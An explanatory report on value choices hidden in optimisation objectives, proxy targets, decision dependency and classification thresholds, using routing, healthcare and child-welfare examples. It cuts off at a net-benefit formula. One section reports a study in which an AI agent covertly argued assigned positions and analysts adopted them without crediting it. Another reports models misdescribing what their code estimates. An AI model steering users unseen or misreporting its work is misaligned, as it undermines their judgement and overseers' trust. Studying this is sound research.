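# Value assumptions and blind spots in the metrics that automated decision systems optimise

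## What an internal metric is and how it comes to contain value choices

An automated decision system is software, learned from data or written as rules, whose output leads to an action affecting people, with or without a person in between. *Discrimination, intelligence artificielle et decisions algorithmiques* (2025) gives two examples. A spam filter keeps a message out of an inbox without anyone reviewing the choice, while a credit score goes to a bank employee, who grants or refuses the loan. In practice the difference can be small, because the employee may follow the score blindly. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a non-binding guide to the EU's AI Act, treat a recommendation as a decision once software applies it automatically.

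An internal metric is a number inside an automated decision system that the designers or the algorithm optimise, such as a loss, a reward, a score or a performance target. It may differ from the purpose for which an organisation bought the system. The guidelines give the example of an office assistant program whose internal objective may be to answer questions accurately and rarely fail, while its intended purpose is to help a department do its work. The program can do well on its internal objective and still be of little use to the department.

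Kasy (2025) points out in *The Means of Prediction* that somebody has to pick the reward and type it into a computer. That choice of metric contains a value assumption, a judgement about what matters, how much and to whom, which often nobody states. Ricky Mouser, a philosopher who studies how AI researchers turn ideas such as fairness into numbers, remarks in *Valuation Pipelines in AI*, on the Blog of the APA, that they spend little time deciding which metrics to use. Most copy the metrics used in popular papers, so some metrics spread for reasons unrelated to their merit.

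### The parts of an optimisation

Many automated decision systems choose by optimisation: they compare the decisions open to them and take the one with the best value. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, break any such problem into three parts. The decision variables are the things the system may change. The objective function is the formula that ranks the possible decisions. The constraints are conditions that every permitted decision must meet, whatever its value under the objective function. *Inverse Optimality for Fair Digital Twins* (2025) gives the standard notation:

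minimise f(u, x) over u, subject to g(u, x) ≤ 0

Here u is the decision, x the current situation, f the objective function and g the constraints. The system then applies the best u to the physical equipment.

Training a machine-learning model has the same form. To fit a straight line to data, the computer varies the slope and the intercept until the sum of squared errors is as small as possible.

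The function f returns one number. Almost any problem an institution faces has several goals, as *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) argues, so somebody has to merge them into that number or leave some out. Consider a company that routes delivery vans. Suppose it charges each route 50 cents per kilometre, 20 dollars per driver hour and p dollars per minute of lateness, and forbids any shift over eight hours. One morning two routes are left to compare:

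- Route A is 60 kilometres long, takes 5 hours and brings parcels a total of 10 minutes late. It costs 130 + 10p dollars.
- Route B is 66 kilometres long, takes 5.2 hours and is on time. It costs 137 dollars.

Route B scores better if p is above 70 cents, and Route A if it is below. Nobody can work out what a minute of a customer's time is worth by measuring the van or the road. Contracts and complaints may inform the figure, but a person at the company sets it.

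### One van route in four steps

Laufer and colleagues follow an optimisation through modelling, measurement, computing and application. The penalty for a late minute is chosen in the modelling step, and the other choices are less visible.

When modelling the problem, the company decides which goals enter the formula. In a survey of vehicle routing research, *A concise guide to existing and emerging vehicle routing problem variants*, Vidal, Laporte and Matl (2019) found that cost is the primary concern in the overwhelming majority of studies. They list other criteria that matter in practice, including balanced workloads, routes simple enough to follow, and harm to outsiders, and note that many plans based on cost alone cannot be carried out. What a modeller leaves out depends on whom the model is for. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, observes that a ride-hailing platform will model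 the car, the price and the driver's rating, but probably not the driver's happiness, which a trade union would want included. The choice of decision variables also involves judgements. For example, letting the software change shifts from day to day assumes that the company is entitled to rearrange drivers' time.

**Measuring.** Each term in the formula needs a figure, and figures cost money. Laufer and colleagues describe a firm that assigns each truck a fixed number of miles per gallon to avoid measuring how speed, traffic lights and fuel grade change consumption. The value choice is plainer when the company wants to share work fairly among drivers. It can count hours, customers or the size of the load, and each choice favours different drivers. For example, a driver who has few stops but climbs four flights of stairs at each one looks idle if the company counts customers. The formula for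 fairness also matters. If one driver works six hours and another eight, software that must minimise the gap can send the first on a two-hour detour that benefits nobody. Vidal and colleagues warn against this kind of measure because an optimiser can satisfy it by making routes longer.

**Computing.** Twenty stops allow about 2.4 quintillion different orders of delivery, and a computer cannot try them all. Engineers use a relaxation, which swaps the problem for an easier one, for example by loosening a constraint, or an approximation, which accepts an answer close to the best. A good approximation comes with a guarantee, such as a cost at most 10 per cent above the minimum. For many large problems, the search ends without proof that the answer is the best one. Chen, Kronqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Aware Fleet Scheduling for On-Demand Urban Air Mobility with Alternative Flight Paths*,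 planned flights of small aircraft between landing sites in Stockholm. Their algorithm found a workable schedule in all twenty test cases with 100 transport requests, but it proved only one of the schedules optimal within the hour allowed. The van company makes a value choice when it decides when to stop searching and who bears the shortfall. A slightly worse route may use more fuel, or it may get the same driver home late each evening.

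**Applying.** The driver now receives the route and may well disagree with it. *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (2023) reports that expert drivers often take routes other than those that minimise time or distance. *Probability estimation and structured output prediction for learning preferences* (2022) attributes this mainly to things missing from the objective function, such as congestion and places to park. Amazon released a set of its drivers' real routes and invited researchers to build software that imitates them. A company that instead treats the computed route as an order, and logs each departure from it as a fault, has chosen to give drivers' knowledge less weight.

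### Value assumptions, factual assumptions and blind spots

Criticism of a metric can go wrong by confusing value assumptions, factual assumptions and blind spots. The view that a late parcel matters more than a noisy street is a value assumption, which people can dispute but no measurement can refute. The claim that a van burns the same fuel on every mile is a factual assumption, which a fuel gauge can test. Noise that nobody records is a blind spot, meaning a harm or error that doesn't change any number the operator watches.

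A factual mistake can have moral consequences. Vidal and colleagues note that the shortest or quickest route does not have the lowest fuel use or emissions, and that a small increase in distance or time can cut emissions substantially. A company that assumes constant fuel use will miss this trade-off, even if its managers would gladly accept it.

Blind spots are harder to find. If Route B passes 400 bedrooms before six in the morning and Route A passes 40, the calculated costs of the two routes stay the same, because the metric does not count disturbed sleep. Market prices will not fill the gap either. According to *Putting a Price on Immobility* (2025), the prices of on-demand deliveries have mainly reflected operating costs, and there are no comprehensive estimates of what an extra delivery costs society. A blind spot can also last a long time. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026)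 retells the political scientist James Scott's account of German scientific forestry, which from the eighteenth century replaced mixed woodland with evenly spaced timber trees. Timber output and revenue rose, but the soil degraded and the trees became more vulnerable to storms and disease. The damage became visible only after several generations.

The obvious remedy for a blind spot is to measure the missing thing and add it to the formula, as Chen and colleagues did with noise. This replaces the blind spot with a value assumption, which is progress mainly because people can argue about it. When they gave their scheduler four possible paths between each pair of landing sites instead of one, modelled noise exposure fell by 15.14 per cent and total flight distance rose by 10.92 per cent. The operator can now see that trade-off. Their noise term multiplies noise by population density and counts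 only the rise above the background level at each spot. By their formula, an aircraft 300 metres overhead counts about a hundred times as much for a resident whose surroundings are at 40 decibels as for one whose surroundings are at 60. The schedule therefore tends to favour paths over people who already live with more noise, which is defensible because they may barely notice the aircraft, but can also be called unfair because it gives more noise to those who have most.

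### Users, decision subjects and bystanders

A user sees the system's output and can question or reject it before or after it takes effect. In the van company, the dispatcher is a user, and so is the driver if the company allows detours. A decision subject is someone the decision affects, who may not know that the system exists. The customer waiting for a parcel is a decision subject, and so is the driver, because the route determines how long they work that day. Formal work on fairness, such as *Fairness vs Performance* (2026), usually contrasts decision subjects with a decision maker whose goals the system serves.

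Bystanders bear the side effects of decisions about other people. The resident woken at five by the van has no parcel on it and no entry in the database. Laufer and colleagues compare such people to those who live downstream of a factory, whom the pollution reaches although they have no contract with the owner and may not know where it comes from.

Some systems have no users but still have decision subjects. A network controller divides capacity between regions too fast for anyone to review each allocation, and the division determines whose calls drop. An advertising auction decides in a fraction of a second who sees an advertisement for a job or a loan. An automatic benefits check can stop a payment because two records disagree, and the family finds out from its bank balance. The legal definition of AI is a poor guide to which systems have decision subjects. The European Commission names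 a satellite system that predicts traffic and allocates bandwidth as an example of software outside the AI Act's definition of an AI system, because it only improves on established optimisation methods, yet its allocations would still affect a household at the edge of the satellite's coverage.

### Why "optimal" does not justify a decision

Laufer and colleagues mainly argue that calling a decision optimal gives no moral reason to take it. They point out that changing "minimise" to "maximise" in the van company's formula makes the software return the most expensive route it can find, which is just as optimal as the cheapest was. They add that anyone can present any decision as the solution of some optimisation by narrowing the permitted choices far enough and framing the objective to suit. "Optimal" means something only once the speaker has specified the available decisions, the goal and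 the limits.

They then list six problems that designers may neglect, each tied to a step in the life cycle.

| Problem | Step | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecified values | Modelling | A shirt maker minimises the cost of cloth and moves to a factory with dangerous working conditions |
| Poorly drawn decision boundaries | Modelling | A transit authority sets tolls and car-pool lanes separately, although each changes the traffic on which the other depends |
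| Neglect of multiple agents | Modelling | A board without union members puts earnings into dividends and none into pay |
| Mislabelling and mismeasurement | Measuring | A health programme predicts patients' costs as a proxy for their needs |
| Faulty solution steps | Computing | A firm solves an easier version of its problem and calls the answer optimal |
| "Optimal" as a justification | Applying | A manager settles on a decision and afterwards builds an optimisation that yields it |

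The argument is conceptual and uses cases from other people's research. It shows that these failures can happen and where to look for them, but not how common they are. Laufer and colleagues call optimisation a powerful tool and ask for empirical studies of its effects.

Rehak reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Before software can search for a better city or a better budget, someone has to define "better". In contested matters, that means answering the same political question that people sometimes hope software will let them avoid.

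Kasy would object to the word "neglect", because he argues that in most cases where AI does harm, the algorithm works as intended and the objective suits the people who control it. Autor (2026), reviewing the book, repeats its example of Facebook, whose algorithms maximise engagement and profit as designed, while harm to teenagers' mental health is, from the company's point of view, somebody else's problem. A checklist helps a careless designer but does little about one who gains from the omission, so the two accounts call for different remedies. Laufer and colleagues concede that telling a careless omission from a deliberate one takes evidence from outside the model.

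### The case for a written objective

A good reply to these concerns is that human decision makers also have priorities, and nobody can inspect them. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) makes this argument about hiring, admissions and bail. A manager accused of discrimination may lie about why one candidate seemed better than another, or may not know. An investigator can ask which outcome an algorithm was trained to maximise and on which data, then change one fact about an applicant and see whether the result changes. If a firm trained its hiring software to predict sales revenue, that choice is on record, and a court can ask whether revenue was a reasonable goal.

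Having to state objectives for a machine may also expose trade-offs that had been obscure, Coyle and Weller (2020) suggest in *'Explaining' machine learning reveals policy challenges*. Many public policies have aims that are never made explicit, according to Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*. People don't need technical training to discuss these choices. Autor compares the discussion to voting on who has the right of way at a crosswalk, which takes no knowledge of engines.

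This seems right, within limits. Anyone who reads the van company's formula can see that a late minute costs p dollars and can demand a different figure, which they could not do with a dispatcher working by instinct. But Kleinberg and colleagues say this depends on the law requiring organisations to store the data and the algorithm's components and to open them to examination. Without such safeguards, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. The advantage also shrinks when nobody wrote the objective. *Inverse Optimality for Fair Digital Twins* notes that an explicit formula for fairness or comfort is often unavailable. A company that trains its software on past routes inherits its drivers' priorities, with no written formula to dispute. Blind spots are the hardest case, because a reader will notice that the formula has no term for noise only if they have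 already thought of the people asleep along Route B.

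## Choosing what to measure: proxies and prediction targets

In many automated decision systems, software estimates something such as how much care a patient will need, how likely a borrower is to repay or how long someone will stay out of work, and an organisation bases its decision on that estimate. Before engineers can train the model, somebody has to choose its target variable, the column of data it learns to predict. The loss function measures the model's error against that column, so careful engineering afterwards does not correct a poor choice of target.

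### From a goal to a column of data

Suppose a hospital wants to offer extra nursing support to the patients who need it most. The work might run as follows.

1. The hospital names what it wants to know, which is health need. This is a construct, something nobody can read directly from a database.
2. Staff look through the records they already hold, such as bills, diagnoses and emergency visits.
3. They pick a recorded quantity to stand in for the construct. If they pick next year's bills, spending becomes the proxy for need.
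4. Engineers take old records and train a model to predict each patient's later bills from what the hospital knew beforehand.
5. The software scores current patients, and the hospital offers places to those with the highest scores.

By the last step, people tend to talk about need again, although the score forecasts spending. Whether that matters depends on construct validity, which is how well a measure captures the concept it stands for. Construct validity is separate from predictive accuracy. A model could forecast every bill exactly and still rank patients badly by need if some seriously ill people have small bills.

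The choice of target can also decide which groups lose out. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe several ways this happens. An employer may select for a quality that is more common in some groups than in others. The records may be less accurate for some people, as when police software measures crime by arrests, which are a racially biased record of it. Or the available data may predict the target well for most people but poorly for a minority, who then suffer more of the errors.

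Some targets look questionable from the start. Passi and Barocas give the example of American universities that predict how strongly each applicant will respond to a discount. A university could spend $20,000 on one poor student's tuition. It could also split that money into discounts for four wealthier students who would otherwise go elsewhere, which can bring in an extra $240,000 over four years. Most projects don't begin with so plain an aim, and people make the value choices later, while trying to get the data to work.

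### A car-loan project and its chain of proxies

Passi and Barocas watched this happen at a large American e-commerce company, where one of them worked as a data scientist for six months in 2017. A subsidiary they call CarCorp sold car dealers the details of people, known as leads, who wanted a loan but had poor credit or little credit history. CarCorp wanted to improve the quality of its leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

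Staff disagreed about what made a good lead. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the car the person wanted. The business team eventually agreed that a good lead was one the dealer could finance. Dealers had different approval rules, so the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to approve financing.

That plan needed records of dealers' past decisions. CarCorp had processed close to two million leads in 2017, but few dealers reported back on whom they had financed, because they had little to gain. The team turned instead to credit scores, which matter a good deal to dealers. American law prevented CarCorp from getting exact scores without each person's consent, so it relied on approximate ranges, which it held for about a tenth of its leads. The ranges came from different suppliers and overlapped. Market research and trade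 wisdom suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances, so the team redefined a good lead as someone with a credit score over 500.

Passi and Barocas describe a chain of proxies in which the credit score stood in for the dealer's decision, which stood in for whether the person could get finance, which stood in for quality. Each substitution was a reasonable response to a practical obstacle. But the model did little better than chance for people with credit scores of 476–525, and the company halted the project two months later.

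The change of target would have affected borrowers in ways that nobody on the team set out to decide. Under the matching plan, nearly everyone had some chance of reaching a dealer, but the software would have learned dealers' existing preferences, including any prejudices. Under the credit-score plan, people with scores below 500 might never have reached a dealer, even though some dealers had perhaps financed such people before, but dealers might also have considered applicants unlike those they had accepted in the past. Passi and Barocas decline to say which plan is fairer, because that depends on whether one cares more about widening access to loans or about correcting dealers' biases. The staff never explicitly debated this question and instead discussed data, cost and whether the model worked.

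This is one abandoned project at one company, though Passi and Barocas report similar dynamics in other projects there. For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about how they had constructed targets in past work. The interviewers also asked them to reason aloud about a hypothetical project.

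In textbook, top-down measurement, a researcher who wants to measure proficiency in mathematics defines it, designs a test and then collects the scores. The people Guerdan and colleagues interviewed mostly started with existing data and rearranged it until it seemed close enough to what they wanted to measure. This is a form of "bricolage", the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's word for making do with the materials at hand.

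They judged a candidate target by its validity, simplicity, predictability and portability, and by the resources it required. When a candidate failed, they might swap it for another, as CarCorp did, or combine several outcomes into a single target. A school could, for example, combine attendance, grades and exam results into one measure of progress. A combined target can capture more of the construct, but somebody again has to choose the weights, such as how many absences equal a failed exam.

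Data scientists therefore weigh validity against four other considerations. One of these, predictability, has an advantage because a computer can calculate how well a model predicts each candidate target, whereas judging validity requires an argument about what the construct means. Guerdan and colleagues do not conclude that data scientists should return to the textbook method. Their interviewees often knew that their targets were imperfect, sometimes found good solutions that no advance plan would have produced, and sometimes gave up a project when they could not find an acceptable one. But most existing software for checking models helps only after someone has chosen the target.

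### Health costs as a proxy for health needs

The best-known case of a wrong prediction target comes from Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra nursing time and help with appointments. The algorithm, which did not use race as an input, predicted each patient's medical costs in the coming year.

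The researchers had records from a large teaching hospital for about 6,000 Black and 43,500 White patients, including their scores, later costs, diagnoses and test results. For the programme, the hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile. The researchers could test whether the score measured need by checking whether Black and White patients with the same score were about equally ill.

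At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's risk scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The gap arose because the algorithm predicted costs. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on those who were Black. People who have trouble getting to a doctor, or have reason to distrust one, receive less treatment and so have smaller bills. The algorithm learned this pattern correctly and scored Black patients as if they needed less care.

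To measure the gap's effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent in the simulation.

That rise came from reassigning places by hand, although people sometimes attribute it to training the algorithm on a better measure. The researchers also trained models of the same kind, on the same patients, to predict different targets. The change was smaller, but the share of Black patients in the highest-scoring group still nearly doubled, from 14.1 per cent when the model predicted total costs to 26.7 per cent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

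The algorithm looked accurate because its developers and buyers had compared its predictions with costs. It was also well calibrated by race: Black and White patients with the same score had about the same later costs, so a fairness check that compared predicted with actual spending would have passed it. As Passi and Barocas explain, developers normally test a model on held-out data from the same source, with the same column as the right answer. If that column misstates what they care about, the test repeats the error and measures how well the model predicts the label. Finding the error requires a different measure of the construct, such as the diagnoses and test results that Obermeyer and colleagues used. The report returns to such tests under auditing.

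The number of chronic conditions a patient has is a better proxy for need than their medical bills, but still an imperfect one. People with little access to care will have conditions that no doctor has diagnosed, so their records will be incomplete. An unweighted count also treats mild asthma and heart failure as equal. A hospital whose programme mainly prevents emergency admissions could reasonably prefer a different target, since the sickest patients are not always the ones whose admissions a nurse can prevent.

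Obermeyer and colleagues took their findings to the algorithm's developer, which confirmed them on its own national data covering about 3.7 million patients. Together they tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores by 84 per cent. The developer could thus correct most of the bias without new data or a new type of model. Because the trial used stored records, it provides evidence about scores, but not about how many health systems adopted a corrected version or whether more Black patients received care as a result.

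### When past decisions shape the recorded outcome

A target can be wrong even if it records exactly what the organisation cares about, because earlier decisions may have changed the outcomes. Intensive treatment makes patients healthier, for example, so the records show that those who received it did well. A model trained on these records may classify similar patients as low risk and not in need of the treatment. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) calls this decision dependency.

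In child-welfare screening, for example, a hotline worker receives a report about a child and decides whether to screen the case in, which leads to an investigation and perhaps services for the family, or to screen it out. The worker needs to know how much danger the child would be in if nobody intervened. The agency's records instead show what happened to past children after workers had intervened in some cases and not in others.

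To state the difference precisely, let X be what the worker knows at the time of the call. T is the worker's decision, 1 for screening in and 0 for screening out. Y is the recorded outcome, 1 if somebody reports the child again within six months and 0 otherwise. Y(0) is the outcome the child would have had if the worker had screened the case out, whatever the worker actually decided. E means the average, and a vertical bar means "among cases with".

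- E[Y | X] is the average recorded outcome among children with features X, under the mix of decisions that workers made in the past.
- E[Y(0) | X] is the average outcome the same children would have had if workers had screened out every one of them.

A model trained on all the records estimates E[Y | X], but the worker needs E[Y(0) | X]. An invented example with two types of case shows how much the two can differ.

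| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Past reports | 100 | 100 |
| Screened in | 80 | 10 |
| Reported again after screening in | 8 | 2 |
| Screened out | 20 | 90 |
| Reported again after screening out | 10 | 18 |
| Recorded risk, E[Y \| X] | 18% | 20% |
| Risk if screened out, E[Y(0) \| X] | 50% | 20% |

Workers recognised type A as dangerous and investigated most of those cases, and the services helped. A model trained on all 200 records would therefore rank type A slightly below type B. If workers relied on the model and stopped investigating type A cases, half of the children in them would come back to the agency's attention.

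The remedy in this example is to train only on the children whom workers screened out. In symbols:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

Another method keeps the same cases but weights each one by one divided by its probability of being screened out. Workers screened out a fifth of type A, so each of those 20 cases counts five times, and the 10 repeat reports count as 50 out of 100.

Both methods depend on assumptions that the data cannot confirm. The main one, conditional ignorability, is that among children with the same recorded features, workers' decisions were unrelated to how the child would have fared. But a worker may screen a case in because the caller sounded afraid, which the database does not record. The cases left for training would then be the less worrying ones, and the model would underestimate the danger. The other assumption, overlap, is that workers screened out at least some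 cases of every type. If they always investigated reports about infants with broken bones, the data cannot show what happens to such infants without an investigation. A later section covers the related problem of selective labels, where an outcome is recorded only for cases decided one way.

Correcting for decision dependency does not solve the problem of choosing a proxy. A repeat report is only a proxy for harm, because it also depends on whether a neighbour or teacher decides to call. Zhang and Coston's healthcare example has the same problem. Its target, a patient's expected cost without extra care, is the right kind of quantity for the decision, but cost is still only a proxy for health need.

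Using E[Y(0) | X] as the target also involves a value assumption, because ranking people by how badly they would do without help gives priority to the worst off. An agency could instead rank them by how much help would improve their prospects, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], where Y(1) is the outcome with help. Zhang and Coston note that job-training programmes can reasonably follow either approach. The two lists may contain different people, since someone with very poor prospects may gain little from a short course. The agency can estimate both quantities statistically, but to choose between them it has to decide whom its programme is for.

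Benefit is harder to estimate than risk, and ranking people by it may be hard to put into practice. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) mentions a large pilot study that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool recommending the employment programme with the greatest estimated effect for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it. Ranking by risk has had mixed results. In Wisconsin, an observational study of a system that predicts which pupils will drop out found weak or no effects on their success. At Georgia State University, a six-year randomised trial found that using data to advise students raised graduation by 7 percentage points. These programmes differed in many ways besides their targets, so comparing them cannot show which kind of target works better. The comparison does support the main complaint of Liu and colleagues,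 that organisations judge most such systems by their predictive accuracy and seldom by whether anybody ends up better off.

### Whether language models choose the right target

Analysts increasingly ask a large language model to write the code for a predictive model, and unless they specify a target, the language model chooses one. To test how well language models choose, Zhang and Coston gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic a description of a problem, a list of the variables and ten example rows, and asked for code. The problems concerned child-welfare screening, enrolment in a care-management programme and enrolment in job training. In all of them, the sensible target was the outcome without the intervention.

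They repeated each request 30 times under seven versions of the prompt. One version gave no hint about the target. Three explained in plain language how the intervention affects outcomes and how the organisation would use the predictions, with increasing detail about the target. Another stated the target and the main assumption in formal notation. Another told the model to train only on people who had not received the intervention, and the last combined the target, assumption and procedure. The table gives the share of responses whose code estimated the right quantity, for three of the seven prompts.

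| Prompt | Models tested | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | Six, in August 2026 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| No hint | Five newer, in September 2026 | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Plain description of the setting | Six, in August 2026 | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Plain description of the setting | Five newer, in September 2026 | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Target, assumption and procedure | Six, in August 2026 | 99% | 100% | 99% |
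| Target, assumption and procedure | Five newer, in September 2026 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The newer models can choose the right target. They did so almost every time when the prompt included a few sentences about how the intervention changes outcomes, even if it did not name the target. But an analyst who thinks to write those sentences has probably noticed the problem already. One who hasn't noticed it will send something closer to the prompt without a hint, and with that prompt the newer models chose the wrong target 98 per cent of the time in healthcare.

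The models may have done better in employment partly because they remembered the data. The data come from a job-training experiment that economists have used for decades to teach this issue, and Zhang and Coston suspect that it was in the models' training data. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote suitable code in all 30 employment responses. In child welfare, where the records were newly invented, Fable did so in 7 responses and Opus in 24.

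Many responses described the problem but did not fix it in their code. Without a hint, the newer models did this in 57 per cent of child-welfare responses, 40 per cent of healthcare responses and 14 per cent of employment responses. The code in one employment response trained a model on everybody's earnings, and the accompanying text warned that the predictions reflected the historical mix of people with and without training. In child welfare, 63 of the 86 responses with this mismatch contained such a warning, but in healthcare only 25 of 60 did. A careful reader could act on the warning, but if the code goes straight into an automated system, the scores will appear without it.

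Some responses misleadingly described their code as estimating risk without intervention. This was most common among the older models when the prompt described the setting, at about 8 per cent of responses. It was rare among the newer models. Even when the code was correct, responses usually did not state the assumptions it relied on. When told to train only on people without the intervention, the older models named an assumption in 2.4 per cent of their correct responses and the newer models in 21 per cent.

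Zhang and Coston graded the responses with Claude Opus 4.8, which was also one of the models they tested, and checked a sample by hand. The grader's judgements of whether the code had the right target matched theirs in 104 of 105 responses from the newer models. They did not run the code or study analysts at work, and the child-welfare and healthcare records were synthetic. The experiment also tests for a mistake that has a known fix. It does not directly test whether a language model would identify cost as a poor proxy for need, a problem that no change of training sample can fix.

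### Analysts who follow their AI agent

One might expect an analyst who reviews the code to catch a bad target. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how independent such judgement is. They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. The participants worked for about an hour with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code, and then recommended whether to expand or end the programme.

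In the study reported in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), participants had to make four decisions on which experts could reasonably differ. They had to decide whether to judge the programme by crop yield per hectare or by yield per unit of operating cost, which method of comparison to use, which farms to include, and whether to weight farms by production. For each decision, a coin flip that the participant didn't know about determined which option the agent would favor. The agent had instructions to make the best honest case for that option.

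Participants chose the agent's side in 86 per cent of these decisions, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The figure was 92 per cent for the outcome measure alone, according to Zhang and Coston. The agent's position also made participants 53 percentage points more likely to abandon a side they had already taken.

Its direct effect on the final recommendation about whether to keep the programme was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and could have been due to chance. The earlier choices of what to measure and how seem to have mattered more. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations from the coin flips alone, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation.

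Both options were designed to be defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. A good argument may have persuaded some participants, and the study cannot distinguish them from those who simply went along. The study was also small, concerned an invented cooperative with nothing at stake, and tested one company's agent, with that company's researchers among its authors. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. These weaknesses alone are unlikely to explain an effect this large, though it could be smaller among people who know their own data well and will have to live with the result.

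The participants' accounts of their choices suggest that documentation cannot be relied on to explain why a system has its target. When they justified their decisions afterwards, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Documentation of such a project would name the outcome measure and give a sensible reason for it, but readers could not tell that the choice had begun with a coin flip.

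## Choosing which errors matter: thresholds, loss functions and accuracy measures

A predictive model usually returns a probability, such as a 12 per cent chance that a patient has cancer. Somebody has to choose the threshold, which is the probability above which the system acts, for example by booking a scan. The system raises a false alarm when it acts on a healthy patient, and makes a miss when it fails to act on a sick one. Lowering the threshold produces fewer misses but more false alarms, so whoever sets it trades one kind of harm for the other.

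### The threshold with the lowest expected cost

Let p be the probability that a patient is ill, C_FP the loss from a false alarm and C_FN the loss from a miss. Suppose that correct decisions cause no loss.

- If the system acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP.
- If it does not act, it is wrong with probability p, so the expected cost is p × C_FN.

Acting is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than p × C_FN. Solving for p gives the best threshold:

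t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold t depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is ten times as bad, t is 1/11, so the system should act when the probability is above about 0.09. A threshold of 0.5 is right only if both errors are equally bad. Many software tools use 0.5 unless someone changes it, so a team that never discusses the threshold has still made a value assumption. If misses are in fact ten times as bad, the team's system would fail to act on a patient with a 40 per cent chance of cancer, although the expected harm of ignoring her is nearly seven times that of acting.

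The formula can also be used in reverse, since a threshold of t implies that a miss is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, apply this to ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. The usual threshold of 10 per cent means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. Discussions with clinicians from different countries produced thresholds from 5 per cent, which accepts up to 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one, to 40 per cent, which accepts up to 1.5. Specialists in the same disease therefore differed by a factor of almost 13 on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm.

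The formula works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about one in ten of the patients who score 10 per cent are ill. If a model doubles every probability, a threshold of 1/11 on its scores corresponds to a true probability of 1/22, which implies that a miss is 21 times as bad as a false alarm. The formula also assumes that a given error is equally bad for every patient and that the system can act on any number of patients. A hospital with 30 places on a programme in effect sets its threshold at the thirtieth-highest score, however bad each kind of error is.

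The threshold also depends on whose costs are counted. Sargeant and Magnusson (2025), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, describe automated decisions with a similar calculation, which uses each outcome's value to the decision-maker. A benefits office whose software stops payments when it suspects fraud might put a missed fraud at $900 and a wrongly stopped payment at $100 of staff time, which gives a threshold of 0.1. If the office added $2,600 to the cost of a wrongly stopped payment, for the harm to a family that cannot pay its rent, the threshold would be 0.75.

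Some teams choose the threshold that maximises a statistic. A popular one is the Youden index, which adds the share of sick patients the system flags to the share of healthy patients it doesn't. Van Calster and colleagues object that maximising this index implicitly sets the best threshold at the prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease. A miss then counts as 19 times as bad as a false alarm when the prevalence is 5 per cent, but only equally bad when it is 50 per cent, even though the harm to a patient whose cancer is missed may be the same in both cases.

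### Accuracy and net benefit

Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show that judging models by accuracy amounts to judging them by the total harm of their errors, assuming a false positive is as harmful as a false negative. They point out that in criminal sentencing this would treat wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad, contrary to most legal and ethical thinking.

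In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 patients are ill. The hospital considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm, so a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm in the table and a miss counts as 10. The hospital can buy system A, which flags few patients, or system B, which flags many. The table also includes the two policies that need no software, flagging no one and flagging everyone.

| | Cases found | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost | Net benefit |
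|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 95% | 500 | 0 |
| System A | 20 | 10 | 96% | 310 | 0.019 |
| System B | 45 | 155 | 84% | 205 | 0.0295 |
| Flag everybody | 50 | 950 | 5% | 950 | −0.045 |

B is less accurate than having no system at all, but it is clearly the best option given how the hospital itself weighs the errors.

The last column shows net benefit, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006. *Validation of the Toronto recurrence inference using machine-learning*, a study of a model for liver cancer that returns after a transplant, gives the formula in plain counts:

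net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

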